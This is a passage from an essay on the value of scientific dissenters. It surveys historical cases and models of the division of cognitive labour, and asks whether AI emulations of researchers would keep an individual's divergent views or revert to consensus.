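Continental drift was one of Solomon's main cases. Drift explained the fossils and the traces of glaciers, but rival theories had successes too, so geologists were right to disagree, though their reasons weren't purely rational. Those who worked in the southern hemisphere saw more of the matching rocks and tended to favour drift, and specialists tended to give most weight to evidence from their own speciality. Solomon thinks this did little harm, since a community can distribute its effort well even if every member is biased. The same reasoning suggests that a dissenter's value depends on what other people are doing, so an extra supporter of drift would have helped more in 1930 than in 1970.

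### Dissenters who were wrong

Wegener and Marshall are famous because they were right. Other dissenters had similar qualities.

Peter Duesberg, a molecular biologist at Berkeley, had helped discover the first cancer gene in a retrovirus and belonged to the US National Academy of Sciences. In 1987 he argued that HIV, itself a retrovirus, was harmless and did not cause AIDS. He later blamed AIDS on recreational drugs and some of the medicines used against HIV. Studies of people with haemophilia were hard to reconcile with this, because death rates rose sharply only among those who had caught HIV from blood products. From 1996, combinations of drugs that block the virus greatly reduced deaths from AIDS, but Duesberg didn't change his mind.

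In March 1989 two electrochemists, Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons, announced at the University of Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature. They had passed a current through heavy water with a palladium electrode and measured more heat than they thought chemistry could explain. Fusion on that scale should also have released a dangerous amount of radiation, but neither man was harmed. Other laboratories tried to reproduce the result within weeks, and most of the careful attempts found nothing. Fleischmann was a leading figure in his field, so he had the training Kuhn asked for.

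Linus Pauling had won two Nobel Prizes, one for chemistry and one for peace, when he began to promote large doses of vitamin C for colds in 1970. He and the surgeon Ewan Cameron later reported that vitamin C greatly prolonged the lives of cancer patients. The Mayo Clinic ran two randomised trials, published in 1979 and 1985, and found no benefit. Pauling was also wrong about quasicrystals, which are solids whose atoms form an ordered pattern that never repeats. Dan Shechtman found one in 1982, and Pauling insisted for the rest of his life that it was an ordinary crystal with several parts grown together. That was the consensus view at first, but as other researchers confirmed Shechtman's result, Pauling became the dissenter without changing his opinion. Shechtman received the Nobel Prize in 2011.

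All these people were skilled and persistent, and most of them had better reputations than Marshall had in 1982. We can't tell from a list of vindicated dissenters how many others there were. Suppose historians can name 20. If they came from 200 serious dissenters, the success rate is 10 percent, but if they came from 20,000, it is 0.1 percent. In the toy model, an independent approach needed about a 0.3 percent chance of success to be a better choice than joining the main one, so contrarians would be very valuable at the first rate and a waste of effort at the second.

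A proper estimate would start from a list of dissenters drawn up before anyone knew who was right, such as every researcher who in 1980 rejected the majority view on a central question in medicine. Someone would follow them for forty years, count how many changed their field, and compare them with equally able colleagues who stayed in the mainstream. Nobody seems to have done this. It would be difficult because many dissenters give up early and leave few publications, and because "right" is hard to define, since Wegener was right that continents move but wrong about why. Some successful ideas are also missing from the usual list because their proponents failed to convince anyone. Lykoudis, for example, would be little known outside Greece if Marshall hadn't succeeded.

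### When dissent does harm

In the toy model, a failed approach has zero value, but Duesberg's did harm. In 2000 the South African president, Thabo Mbeki, appointed him and other sceptics to an advisory panel on AIDS, and the government delayed giving out antiretroviral drugs. Pride Chigwedere and colleagues (2008) estimated that the delays caused more than 330,000 deaths by 2005.

In a 2015 article on climate scepticism, the philosophers Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner asked when dissent harms research itself. Their example was scientists who had to spend time answering a stream of poor objections, and who became more cautious in what they said because of personal attacks. They proposed four conditions that together are enough to make dissent harmful to knowledge: wrongly rejecting the accepted hypothesis would have severe consequences; the dissenting research breaks established standards;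 it accepts more risk to the public to reduce the risk to producers, such as companies that would bear the cost of regulation; and the producers and the public are largely different people.

These conditions fit industry campaigns better than they fit Duesberg, whose theory protected no obvious producer. Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann, who have written a book on dissent, doubt that anyone can apply such criteria reliably, because scientists often disagree about which standards matter and whether someone has broken them. Early critics of Warren and Marshall also thought the pair's evidence fell short.

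The mechanism in the climate case matters for emulations because a thousand copies of a wrong contrarian could write far more objections in a year than one person can. A field might not have time to answer them all, even if every copy argues in good faith.

### What happens when a leading scientist dies

Large datasets avoid part of the selection problem because they include the work that failed. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) is a well-known test of Max Planck's remark that a new truth wins when its opponents die. The economists identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at an average age of 61. They used an algorithm that compares the topics of articles, and ignores who cites whom, to divide these scientists' recent work into 3,076 small subfields. They compared these with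 31,142 similar subfields whose eminent scientists were still alive.

After a star's death, former collaborators published 20.7 percent fewer papers in the subfield than the comparison predicted, while everyone else published 8.6 percent more. Within five years, this increase fully offset the decline. Most of the new authors came from other fields. The number of papers by non-collaborators that reached the top 1 percent by citations rose by about 38 percent, while the number in the bottom quarter didn't increase.

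The stars had not obviously blocked anyone. Only three of the 452 sat on an NIH funding panel in their last five years, and another three edited journals. The effect was larger for the most accomplished stars, so Azoulay and colleagues suspect that outsiders didn't want to compete with them. Outsiders also seemed to enter less where the star's collaborators held influential positions, although some of these differences were too uncertain to be strong evidence.

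This is good evidence that one dominant person can make a subfield less varied, but weaker evidence that dissenters drive progress. The newcomers worked on the subfield's usual questions with newer ideas from elsewhere, and their papers did not radically disrupt it, according to a citation measure. They wrote correspondingly less in their previous fields, so total output didn't rise. The economists call the effect on society ambiguous, since a dominant scientist may help a young field make progress. An emulation of an eminent researcher would not retire or die, so it might go on discouraging outsiders, though nobody has tested this.

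Azoulay and colleagues note that earlier tests gave little support to Planck's claim that established scientists are slower to accept scientific revolutions. Haochuan Cui and colleagues reopened the question in May 2026 with an analysis of 12.5 million scientists, published in *Science*. Steimer (2026), in *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*, reports that scientists' papers became more novel over a career, meaning that they connected separate areas, but less disruptive. Their references also became older, by about a month for each year of the career, and Pittwire (2026) adds that the paper a scientist cites most often typically came out two years before the scientist's own first publication.

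The result about disruption depends on an index that counts an article as disruptive if more later papers cite it without its references than cite both. Larrègue and Gingras point out that three later papers can be enough for a positive score. When they added the missing country labels to a graph in Cui's article, Iraq and Nigeria had the highest shares of papers scoring above zero, at 57.5 and 56 percent, compared with 34.3 percent for India and 26.9 percent for China. The index may be measuring citation habits, such as a preference for local references. The same objection weakens the finding that newcomers after a star scientist's death were not disruptive, because that finding came from a closely related measure.

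*The Longevity of Innovation* (2026) is less direct evidence, but it fits the star study better. It finds that scientists who keep moving between fields make innovative contributions throughout their careers, while those who stay specialised become less innovative with age. Each move makes a scientist a newcomer again, as Wegener was to geology and Marshall was to research on the stomach.

### Novel papers take longer to succeed

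Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, come closer to supplying a denominator. They took 661,643 papers from 2001, across all the sciences, and looked for pairs of journals that no earlier paper had cited together. A new pair added more to a paper's score if papers rarely cited the two journals alongside the same other journals. About 89 percent of the papers contained no new pair. The researchers called a paper highly novel if its score was in the top 1 percent of its field. They counted each paper's citations over 15 years.

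| Outcome after 15 years | Highly novel papers compared with papers that had no new pair |
|---|---|
| Top 1 percent by citations | odds 57 percent higher |
| Top 10 percent, rather than the middle 80 | odds 18 percent higher |
| Bottom 10 percent, rather than the middle 80 | odds 15 percent higher |
| Top 1 percent by citations from other fields | odds 95 percent higher |
| Top 1 percent by citations from its own field | no clear difference |

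If an ordinary paper has a 1 percent chance of becoming a major hit, a highly novel paper with 57 percent higher odds has about a 1.6 percent chance, so more than 98 in 100 still would not become one. Highly novel papers were less likely than others to be top-cited in the first years after publication, and became more likely only from the fourth year. They also appeared in less prominent journals than one would expect. An evaluator who judges emulations by how colleagues receive their proposals in the first year would therefore tend to prefer the ones that revert to consensus.

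Research can be novel in this sense without dissenting from anything. The paper's example is a 2004 method that put a slicing device inside an electron microscope so that researchers could trace nerve cells through a block of tissue. It combined neuroscience with materials science and contradicted nobody. *New and atypical combinations* tested such measures on 230,854 physics articles and reports that they capture essentially the same property as measures of interdisciplinary research. Wang and colleagues also counted a new pair only if a later paper reused it within three years. They did this to remove trivial pairs and checked the main results under other choices, but the rule may also remove some true failures.

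### Funders that tolerate failure

If novel work takes longer to show results, patient funding should produce more of it. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared two ways to fund biologists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute funds people for years at a time, lets them change direction and tolerates early failure. Standard NIH grants have shorter cycles and defined goals, and a scientist whose project fails is unlikely to get a renewal. The economists followed 73 scientists the institute chose between 1993 and 1995, and compared them up to 2006 with 393 winners of early-career prizes. A second comparison group was 92 scientists with a special NIH award for promising projects, according to MIT News.

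The Hughes scientists produced nearly twice as many papers in the top 1 percent by citations as the prize winners. They also had more flops and took up new topics more often. The comparison adjusted for earlier achievements, but it wasn't a randomised trial, and the institute may have chosen scientists for promise that didn't show in their publication records. The science policy blog Nintil calls the effect perhaps too good to be true and doubts that a programme for a small elite would work as well for everyone.

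In a much larger study of how NIH reviewers treat risk, *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) examined 103,164 grant cycles between 1980 and 2015. They measured risk in four ways and compared renewal rates for the riskiest tenth of grants with those for the safest. The rate was 9.5 percentage points lower for grants with extreme outcomes (good or bad), 11.1 points lower for disruptive work, 6.9 points lower for scientists who had moved away from their own earlier research, and 4.0 points lower for those whose topics stood out from their field's. But more novel grants were more likely to be renewed.

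That last result helps reconcile studies that seem to disagree. *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2012) describes a randomised test at a medical university in which reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. A later study of 49 journals, reported by Jared Wadley for Michigan News, found that reviewers favour novel papers if they are well connected to the existing literature. *Displacing Science* (2024) similarly reports that US funders tend to support unusual combinations of ideas but not work that replaces existing ones. Reviewers seem fairly comfortable with new combinations but less so with work that challenges what they already think. Holm's work is closer to the second kind, and there is less data on how often that kind succeeds.

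### What an emulation could have carried

Warren's dissent began when he saw bacteria on a slide of stomach tissue. An emulation built in 1978 from his writings would have contained nothing about stomach bacteria. If someone had described the slide to it, it would most likely have given the answer in the literature, that bacteria don't live in the stomach and that Palmer had checked more than a thousand patients. It would have reverted to consensus on exactly the point where Warren departed from it. A good emulation might have picked up his habit of pursuing odd details, but someone would still have had to show it this one.

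Choosing the problem depended on similar accidents, so an emulation could have extended Wegener's programme from his writings but not started it. His earlier publications were about the atmosphere, and nothing in them pointed to a theory of continents. His 1915 book stated the theory and its main arguments. An emulation could then have searched the world's geological surveys for matching rocks much faster than du Toit did. By following the argument about floating continents, it might also have predicted some of Wegener's replies to new objections.

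It is also hard for an emulation to reproduce the experiments that persuaded other people. A language model could have suggested longer culture times or a trial of antibiotics, but somebody had to run the trial and wait to see whose ulcers came back. Much alignment research runs on computers, where an AI system can do the experiments, but a generic model can do them as well as an emulation can.

Persistence looks easiest to copy, since a user can instruct a model to keep defending a position. But both Marshall and Pauling persisted, although other laboratories were confirming Marshall's results and refuting Pauling's. A user in 1970 who wanted to emulate one great unorthodox scientist would very likely have chosen Pauling, and a faithful emulation would have kept recommending vitamin C.

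## How many dissenters does a research field need?

Nobody can rerun the history of geology to check whether continental drift would have been accepted sooner with twice as many supporters. In a model, a researcher can change the number of dissenters and run the history again. Philosophers of science have built such models since about 1990. The models give different results for how many dissenters a field needs, mostly because they are built on different assumptions about the problem the field is trying to solve.

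### Twenty chemists and two methods

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined chemists who want to know the structure of a very important molecule. They can take X-ray images of it, or guess and build models out of toy parts. Everyone agrees X-rays are more likely to work. If each chemist picks the better method, they all use X-rays, and nobody finds the structure if X-rays fail on this molecule.

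Kitcher gives each method a *return function*, which is the probability that it succeeds when *n* people work on it. One version is

*p*(*n*) = *p* × (1 − *e*^(−*kn*)),

where *p* is the chance of success with unlimited workers and *k* measures how quickly the method responds to effort. To keep the algebra simple, he assumes that the two methods can't both succeed, so the group's chance is the sum of the two.

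In an example with invented numbers, there are 20 chemists, and *p* is 0.5 for X-rays and 0.3 for model building. With *k* at 0.2 for both, each extra worker closes about 18 percent of the remaining gap.

| Chemists using X-rays | Chemists building models | Chance that the group finds the structure |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 49.1% |
| 19 | 1 | 54.3% |
| 14 | 6 | 67.9% |
| 11 | 9 | 69.5% |
| 10 | 10 | 69.2% |

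The first chemist to leave the X-ray group adds more than five points, because nineteen people can do nearly everything that twenty can. The ninth adds about 0.1 points, and the tenth would do slight harm. So the value of another dissenter depends heavily on how many the field already has.

Kitcher derives a formula for the best number of people on the more promising method:

*n* = (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) / 2*k*,

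where *N* is the size of the field. Everyone should use X-rays only if *p*₁ is more than *e*^(*kN*) times as large as *p*₂. For 20 chemists that is about 55 times. For five chemists it is only 2.7 times, so a small field has much less room for unpromising approaches.

In Kitcher's second version of the return function, the chance of success rises slowly at first and faster once enough people have joined. If ten people are enough to exhaust either method, one person building models has a 0.8 percent chance of success, while ten have the full 30 percent. A lone dissenter on this kind of problem therefore has little chance of success, and Kitcher suggests that laboratory heads can help by taking their students with them when they change direction.

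He also considers selfish chemists who care only about winning a prize, which everyone who uses the successful method has an equal chance of getting. If all 20 use X-rays, each has a 2.5 percent chance of the prize, and a chemist who switches to building models raises that to 5.4 percent. Chemists keep switching until 14 use X-rays and 6 build models, which gives the group nearly the best possible chance of success. In this example, the group is therefore more likely to succeed with selfish chemists than with disinterested ones who all choose the better method.

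Michael Strevens applied similar reasoning to a real custom, the priority rule, in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). Under this rule, whoever makes a discovery first gets the credit, and others working on it get little or none. Strevens argues that the rule helps distribute researchers efficiently between programmes. Romero objects in *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) that this defence assumes findings will replicate, and that the rule discourages people from checking whether they do.

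Both models assume that scientists know what their colleagues are working on. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, relaxed this assumption in a simulation with 500 scientists and two projects. The projects were equally likely to succeed with enough people, but the harder one needed more people. When everybody knew what everybody else was working on, many worked on the harder project, as they should have. When each scientist knew this for only about a third of the field, most chose the easier one, and when they knew it for less than about an eighth, nobody worked on the harder one.

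### Followers and mavericks

Kitcher's chemists choose between two fixed options, but most researchers have many slightly different approaches to choose from. In *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg and Muldoon (2009) represent these approaches as squares on a 101 by 101 grid. An approach is a particular combination of question, instruments, methods of analysis and background theory. Similar approaches are close together, and the height of a square is the significance of what a scientist would learn by using that approach. The grid has two smooth hills, and everything else is flat, with zero significance.

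Simulated scientists start at random places on the flat ground and can see only the eight squares around them. There are three types:

- *Controls* ignore everyone else. They walk in a straight line, with an occasional random turn, and go back and try another direction if the ground falls.
- *Followers* look for neighbouring squares that somebody has already visited and move to one that is higher than their own. If there isn't one, they try an unvisited square.
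- *Mavericks* move to unvisited squares as long as the ground isn't falling. If it falls, they step back and set off in a new direction.

The mavericks seemed far better than the followers. Ten mavericks found both peaks in 99 percent of the runs, after 80 steps on average. Ten followers never found both, and 200 followers did so in only 12 percent of the runs. 400 mavericks visited 90 percent of the squares on the hills within 200 steps, while 400 followers had visited only 17 percent after 1,000 steps.

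Adding ten mavericks to 100 followers raised the share of the hills they explored from 7 to 15 percent, and adding ten to 400 followers raised it from 17 to 28 percent. Since ten mavericks added more to the larger group, Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that mavericks also help followers explore, by leaving trails that lead them out of places where they were stuck. They recommended a field with many followers and a few mavericks.

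Weisberg and Muldoon's results don't quite support that recommendation, because a field made up entirely of mavericks did best in their simulation. They pointed out that being a maverick is expensive, since a maverick can't borrow other people's techniques and equipment. That is plausible, but the simulation didn't include any costs.

### Mistakes in the program

Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, examined the original code and found that two of the three types, followers and controls, didn't behave according to their published rules. A follower was supposed to move to a visited square only if it was higher than its own, but the program also let it move to one of equal height. On flat ground, a follower would therefore step onto a new square, step back to the visited square it had just left, and repeat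 this forever. The controls stood still on flat ground 98 percent of the time.

With the rules corrected, the mavericks lost their advantage.

| 100 scientists of one type | Average steps to find both peaks | Share of the hills explored after 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | 42 | 67% |
| Followers | 52 | 23% |
| Mavericks | 54 | 37% |

In groups of ten, controls found both peaks every time and mavericks only 75 percent of the time. The mavericks' stimulating effect on followers also disappeared. A hundred followers explored 23 percent of the hills on their own and 21 percent when 50 mavericks joined them, so the mixed group's entire gain came from the mavericks' own work. The followers also slightly hindered the mavericks. Fifty mavericks explored 19 percent of the hills alongside 100 followers, but only 12 percent alongside 400.

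Alexander and colleagues also tried a rule borrowed from models of flocking birds, in which scientists swerve away from anyone who comes too close. A hundred scientists who all used this rule explored 86 percent of the hills in 200 steps. The comparison with mavericks isn't entirely fair, because mavericks stop when they reach a peak and the flock keeps moving. Still, the result suggests that scientists can spread out over many approaches even when they all choose them by the same rule.

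Their broader objection is that the value of learning from others depends on the shape of the landscape, which nobody knows for any real field. They tried an *NK landscape*, where an approach is a list of *N* yes-or-no choices and the value of each choice depends on *K* others. Adopting each other's improvements made almost no difference to scientists' progress when these values were random, but sped it up when similar lists had similar values. Weisberg and Muldoon's smooth hills are of the second kind, so they had built in the conditions that make learning from others useful.

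Mistakes would also be a problem for mavericks. If somebody visits the right square but misjudges it, mavericks will avoid it because it's no longer new. This is roughly what happened after Palmer failed to find bacteria in the stomach. A researcher who cared only about novelty would have had no reason to look again.

### Explorers need people who follow them up

In another reply, *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, Thoma (2015) kept the idea of a landscape but changed how scientists move. She objected that followers in the original model spend much of their time repeating work, which is pointless in that model because only the first visit to a square counts. She also thought it unrealistic that scientists know nothing about any approach more than one step from their own.

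Her example of a useful follower is John Hicks, one of the economists who took up John Maynard Keynes's *General Theory* of 1936. The book was original, but it lacked formal models and concrete advice for governments. Hicks, Paul Samuelson and Alvin Hansen supplied much of what was missing by building on the book.

Thoma therefore models two kinds of scientist. *Explorers* go to the unvisited square farthest from other people's work, and *extractors* go to the unvisited square closest to the best thing anyone else has found. When scientists could move and see only one square, groups made up entirely of explorers did best. After 50 rounds, 40 explorers had found 15 percent of the total significance, while an even mix of the two types had found 8 percent. The extractors rarely noticed a successful explorer in time to follow.

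When scientists could move and see three squares or more, mixed groups did best, and their advantage grew with the range up to ten squares, the largest limited range she tried. Mixing also made results more consistent. At a range of ten, the standard deviation after 150 rounds was 12.5 percentage points for extractors alone and 3.1 for a group with 40 percent explorers. When scientists could move anywhere on the grid, mixed groups still did best, but progress slowed again, apparently because all the extractors rushed to the higher hill and neglected the lower one.

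In the mixed groups at a range of ten, each extractor discovered more than four times as much as each explorer. A manager who ranked researchers by how much they personally found would fire the explorers and make the whole group slower. Anyone who tests emulations one at a time and keeps the most productive would make the same mistake.

### Easy problems and hard ones

Pöyhönen's *Value of cognitive diversity in science* (2016) adds two features that Weisberg and Muldoon's model lacked. The more time scientists spend on an approach, the less remains to discover there. The landscape of approaches can also have many small peaks, where every nearby change makes things worse. Scientists can see everyone else's results, but they differ in how large an improvement a colleague's approach must offer, relative to its distance, before they abandon their own and move toward it.

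On a smooth landscape, the type of scientist made little difference. At one typical setting, 50 independent scientists had collected 40.5 percent of the available significance by round 400, compared with 40.1 percent for 50 who readily copied others and 41.1 percent for a varied group.

On bumpy ground, the independent scientists got stuck on small peaks. With 200 bumps, they had collected about 7 percent by round 400, compared with 15 percent for the copiers, who were willing to cross low ground to reach a successful colleague. But the copiers all went to the same hill, and once they had exhausted it, they often failed to find the other one.

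Replacing ten of the 50 copiers with independent scientists fixed this. Usually at least one of the ten was still working on the neglected hill, and the others could join when they stopped making progress on their own. Groups did best with 10 to 20 percent independent scientists. With more than that, too many people were stuck on small peaks. On the bumpiest ground, every group made little progress and success was mostly luck.

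Pöyhönen concludes that diversity helps only on sufficiently hard problems, but Thoma's mixed groups did better on smooth hills. The two models differ in several ways, including whether scientists can jump across the landscape and whether approaches run out, so it isn't clear which difference explains the conflict. Pöyhönen regards such models as computational thought experiments. They show what follows from a set of assumptions, but nobody has good data on how bumpy real research problems are or how scientists decide whom to follow.

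### Disagreement that lasts long enough

The landscape models are about where people look, whereas Kevin Zollman's *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) is about how long they should go on disagreeing. In his model, doctors choose between two treatments without knowing how well either one works. Each doctor uses the treatment that currently looks better, sees how the patients do, and updates on those results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with. If all the doctors come to believe that the better treatment is the worse one, they stop using it and never get the results that could correct them.

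Suppose an old treatment cures 50 percent of patients and a new one cures 60 percent. If a laboratory tries the new treatment on ten patients, there is about a one in six chance that it cures four or fewer and looks worse than the old one. If everybody hears this result and gives up on the new treatment, the field loses the better option. If five laboratories each run their own ten-patient trial before hearing from the others, the chance that all five get such a bad result is about one in 8,000.

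Zollman found that groups in which everyone hears every result agree faster but settle on the worse treatment more often than groups with fewer connections. Stubbornness also protects against early mistakes. If doctors start with strong, opposing opinions, some of them keep testing the unpopular treatment even though they hear all the unfavorable results. But a group that is both stubborn and poorly connected can disagree for so long that it fails to settle on the better treatment, so diversity has to last long enough to produce the evidence and then end.

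Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor re-examined Zollman's model in 2017 and found that fewer connections between researchers help only in a fairly narrow range of cases, where the group is small, the samples are small and the treatments are nearly equal. Otherwise, sharing results is better. The model therefore gives little reason to limit communication in a large field with clear experiments. Alignment research may be closer to the narrow range, since it is small and many of its experiments are hard to interpret.

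### Random groups and the best individuals

Lu Hong and Scott Page published a more famous result in 2004, often summarised as "diversity trumps ability". They put random values on a circle of 2,000 positions. Each problem solver has three step sizes, such as 2, 5 and 9. It moves ahead by one of those steps whenever that leads to a higher value, and stops when none of them does. In a team, each member starts where the previous one stopped. A team of ten solvers chosen at random reached values about two points higher, out of 100, than a team of the ten best individual solvers. The best solvers tended to have similar step sizes, so they got stuck in the same places.

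Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which the mathematician Abigail Thompson criticised in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). She found that it needed an extra assumption to be true, and was then close to trivial. The theorem assumes that no solver always finds the best position, and that wherever one solver gets stuck, another can improve on its position. It also draws solvers from such a large pool that the "best" group consists of many copies of one solver. These copies all get stuck in the same place, while a large enough random group always contains a solver that can continue. Thompson thought the simulation showed the well-known usefulness of randomness in search, but little about diversity among people.

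Patrick Grim, Daniel Singer and colleagues found in 2019 that the result also depends on the values being random. If nearby positions have similar values, a solver who does well on one problem tends to do well on others, and a group of the best can beat a random group. So the model gives no general reason to prefer varied teams to skilled ones. Thompson's criticism still makes the theorem relevant to emulation, because a field that copies its best researcher a thousand times has created the "best" group the theorem describes. The copies might all be very good and still fail on the same problems.

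### One AI adviser for a whole field

*Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, August 2026) simulates a research field that gets advice from AI. It represents a research strategy as 20 yes-or-no choices on an NK landscape. The AI can advise on ten of these, such as how to analyse the data, but not on the other ten, which might include how to work with patients. Each of the 100 research teams can evaluate only some of the choices by itself. In every round, a team copies its most successful neighbour, asks the AI, or tries changing one choice on its own. It keeps a change only if its results improve.

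The basic AI finds the team that is currently doing best and recommends that team's ten computational choices to everyone, whatever they have decided about the other ten. Fazelpour and colleagues ran each setting 1,000 times and compared the results with those for the same field without AI.

This uniform advice helped only when teams used the AI in moderation, could not evaluate many choices themselves, and faced a problem whose two halves were mostly independent, so that good advice for one team was also good for another. When the halves depended more on each other, the AI made little difference at best, and heavy use did harm. Averaged over the settings, the AI reduced the variety of approaches during the search by 25 percent.

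The AI's advice often helped teams early on, even where it hurt them later. Teams that could evaluate only five choices kept a small benefit at the end, but when teams could evaluate 15, the early gains often turned into losses, because capable teams would have found something better if they had kept exploring. The advice did harm by making teams that accepted it alike too soon, and by using up a round in which teams that rejected it could have tried something themselves.

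Fazelpour and colleagues then tested two remedies. In one, the AI recommends the choices of a random team from the top tenth. This worked well when the halves were completely independent, but not when they were closely connected, because a random successful team's methods still didn't suit the team that asked. In the other, the AI looks at all 20 of a team's choices and recommends the one change that would help that team most. This worked under a much wider range of conditions, and with light use, approaches stayed as varied as they had been without AI, or slightly more so.

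Personal advice here means advice that suits the asker's project. A generic model with access to a team's plans and notes might supply some of it, since it doesn't require an AI that thinks like a particular person. The simulated advice is very idealised because it is based on a team's whole strategy and an exact prediction of what any small change will do. Advice that was sometimes wrong performed slightly worse but followed the same pattern. The simulation also leaves out the possibility that personal advice strengthens a researcher's prejudices.

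### Adding copies that revert

Like the uniform adviser, emulations that revert to consensus offer everyone the best-known approach. They would also do research themselves, but the example of the chemists shows that this might add little. If all 20 chemists use X-rays, the group has a 49.1 percent chance of success. A thousand emulations that also use X-rays could raise it to 50 percent at most, while nine workers who build models would raise it to 74 percent.

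Cheap labour also makes unpromising approaches more worth trying. Under Kitcher's formula, 20 chemists should all use X-rays only if that method is about 55 times as promising as the alternative, and 40 chemists should do so only if it is about 3,000 times as promising. A field that can afford a thousand extra workers should therefore spread them over many approaches, including some that a small field would be right to ignore.

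Low retention can be tolerable if the reversion is random. If 100 emulations join the chemists and one in ten builds models, the group's chance rises from 50 to 76 percent, not far below the 80 percent it could reach with unlimited workers on both methods. If the reversion is systematic and none of the 100 builds models, the chance stays at 50 percent. The calculation assumes that ten copies contribute as much as ten different people, which is optimistic if the copies all get stuck in the same places.

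Copies might help most with problems that need a critical mass of researchers. Under Kitcher's slower return function, one dissenter had a 0.8 percent chance of success and ten had 30 percent. Holm never had a laboratory, but nine emulations could bring the number to ten if they stayed with her approach. They wouldn't need to invent it, so a generic model with her written plan might work as well.

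Emulations that revert could still be useful as extractors, who follow up what others have found. In the models of Thoma and Pöyhönen, a good research field has many such members, but it also needs explorers. It's less clear how many explorers a much larger field would need. Suppose a field of 50 has eight independent researchers, or 16 percent, and adds 950 emulations that revert. The independent share falls to 0.8 percent, far below the 10 to 20 percent that worked best in Pöyhönen's model. But the independent scientists in that model helped because at least one of them was usually on the neglected hill, and eight might be enough for that in a field of any size. If so, the number of dissenters matters more than their share. Nobody seems to have tested this by running the model with a thousand scientists.

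The emulations could do harm if people learn from them. A thousand copies that share one opinion and report every result to each other are close to the worst case in Zollman's model, since one unlucky experiment could turn them all against a good idea. If they also publish faster than people do, human researchers may give up on the idea too. This can't happen in Kitcher's model, because his chemists never change their minds about a method because of others' results.

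All these models make research easier than it is, because their scientists get immediate feedback. Scientists on a landscape know how good an approach is as soon as they try it, and Fazelpour's teams reject unhelpful advice at once. In alignment research, a method may look successful for years and then fail on a more capable system, so bad advice would do far more harm than wasting a round. This delay might make dissenters more valuable, because the field needs somebody to doubt methods that seem to work. But it also makes it harder to tell which dissenters to follow, which the extractors in these models need to know.

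Holm has defended one position for ten years, so she also isn't a maverick in Weisberg and Muldoon's sense. Their mavericks have no opinions and just avoid squares that someone else has visited. She is more like one of Zollman's stubborn doctors, or an independent scientist who stays on the hill that everyone else has left. A user could get a maverick without any data about Holm, by giving a generic model a list of every approach in the literature and telling it to try something else, but to get a stubborn doctor the user would at least have to know which position the model should defend.

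## How much of a person's difference from others survives emulation?

An emulation can take Holm's place in a field only if it adopts the positions she would adopt on questions she has never discussed. Nobody seems to have measured how often an emulated researcher does this. Survey researchers have measured something similar for thousands of ordinary people, because companies and social scientists want language models to answer questionnaires in place of respondents.

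### Separating a person from the average

We can learn little about individuals from most of the survey work. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 studies that used simulated respondents, and only six compared the simulated answers with each person's own answers across several questions. All six averaged the error or agreement over answers, and none reported how well predicting the average answer for everyone would do.

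Ahn and colleagues split each answer into the average human answer to that question and the person's deviation from it. In an invented example, Holm, Varga and two colleagues rate from 0 to 100 how confident they are that better raters will fix approval training, and an emulation of each of them answers the same question.

| | Own answer | Own deviation | Emulation's answer | Emulation's deviation |
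|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holm | 30 | −20 | 50 | 0 |
| Varga | 50 | 0 | 30 | −20 |
| First colleague | 60 | +10 | 65 | +15 |
| Second colleague | 60 | +10 | 55 | +5 |

The real answers and the emulations' answers both average 50 and are spread about equally widely, so surveying the four emulations would give nearly the same overall picture as surveying the four people. But the emulation of Holm has reverted to the average, and the emulation of Varga expresses a doubt that Varga doesn't share. The emulations' answers are off by 12.5 points on average, while guessing 50 for everyone would be off by only 10.

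Ahn and colleagues score the emulations by squaring the correlation between the real deviations and the emulated ones. Here the correlation is 0.32, so the emulations explain 10 percent of the variance in the real deviations.

Part of any deviation is noise. If Holm answers 34 a month later, while the average stays at 50, her two deviations are −20 and −16. The stable part is probably around −18. If she also tends to answer 4 points lower than other people on everything, about −14 of that is specific to this question. Ahn and colleagues estimate these shares from tens of thousands of pairs of real answers rather than one person at a time.

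A squared correlation also ignores the size of the deviations. An emulation that reproduced a random tenth of Holm's deviations in full, and gave the average otherwise, would score about 0.1. But an emulation that shrank each deviation to a tenth of its size would score a perfect 1. The measure therefore gives high scores to emulations that deviate in the right direction but stay near the consensus. Small deviations are somewhat useful in a survey, but a researcher who is only slightly more favorable to an unpopular approach than her peers still works on the popular one.

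### What the simulated respondents kept

Ahn and colleagues applied this measure to four public datasets.

| Dataset | Model | Questions | Variance in deviations explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocSci210 | A small open model trained on 170 other studies | 556 outcomes from 40 experiments | 1.8% |
| Megastudy | GPT-4.1 | 133 questions from new studies | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini | 49 survey questions | 5.3% |
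| ANES | GPT-3 | Four political attitudes | 10.8% |

Careless answering alone can't explain such low figures. In Twin-2K-500, 2,058 participants answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart. Stable differences between people made up 61.2 percent of the variance in deviations, and noise made up the other 38.8 percent. The emulations' 5.3 percent is about a twelfth of what a perfect predictor could have reached.

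The emulations recovered about a third of people's general tendency to answer high or low, but only about a tenth of the much larger part of their difference from others that is specific to each question. A person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58 percent of that question-specific part. These views are therefore fairly predictable when the person has already been asked the question, but a new problem has no earlier answer to predict from.

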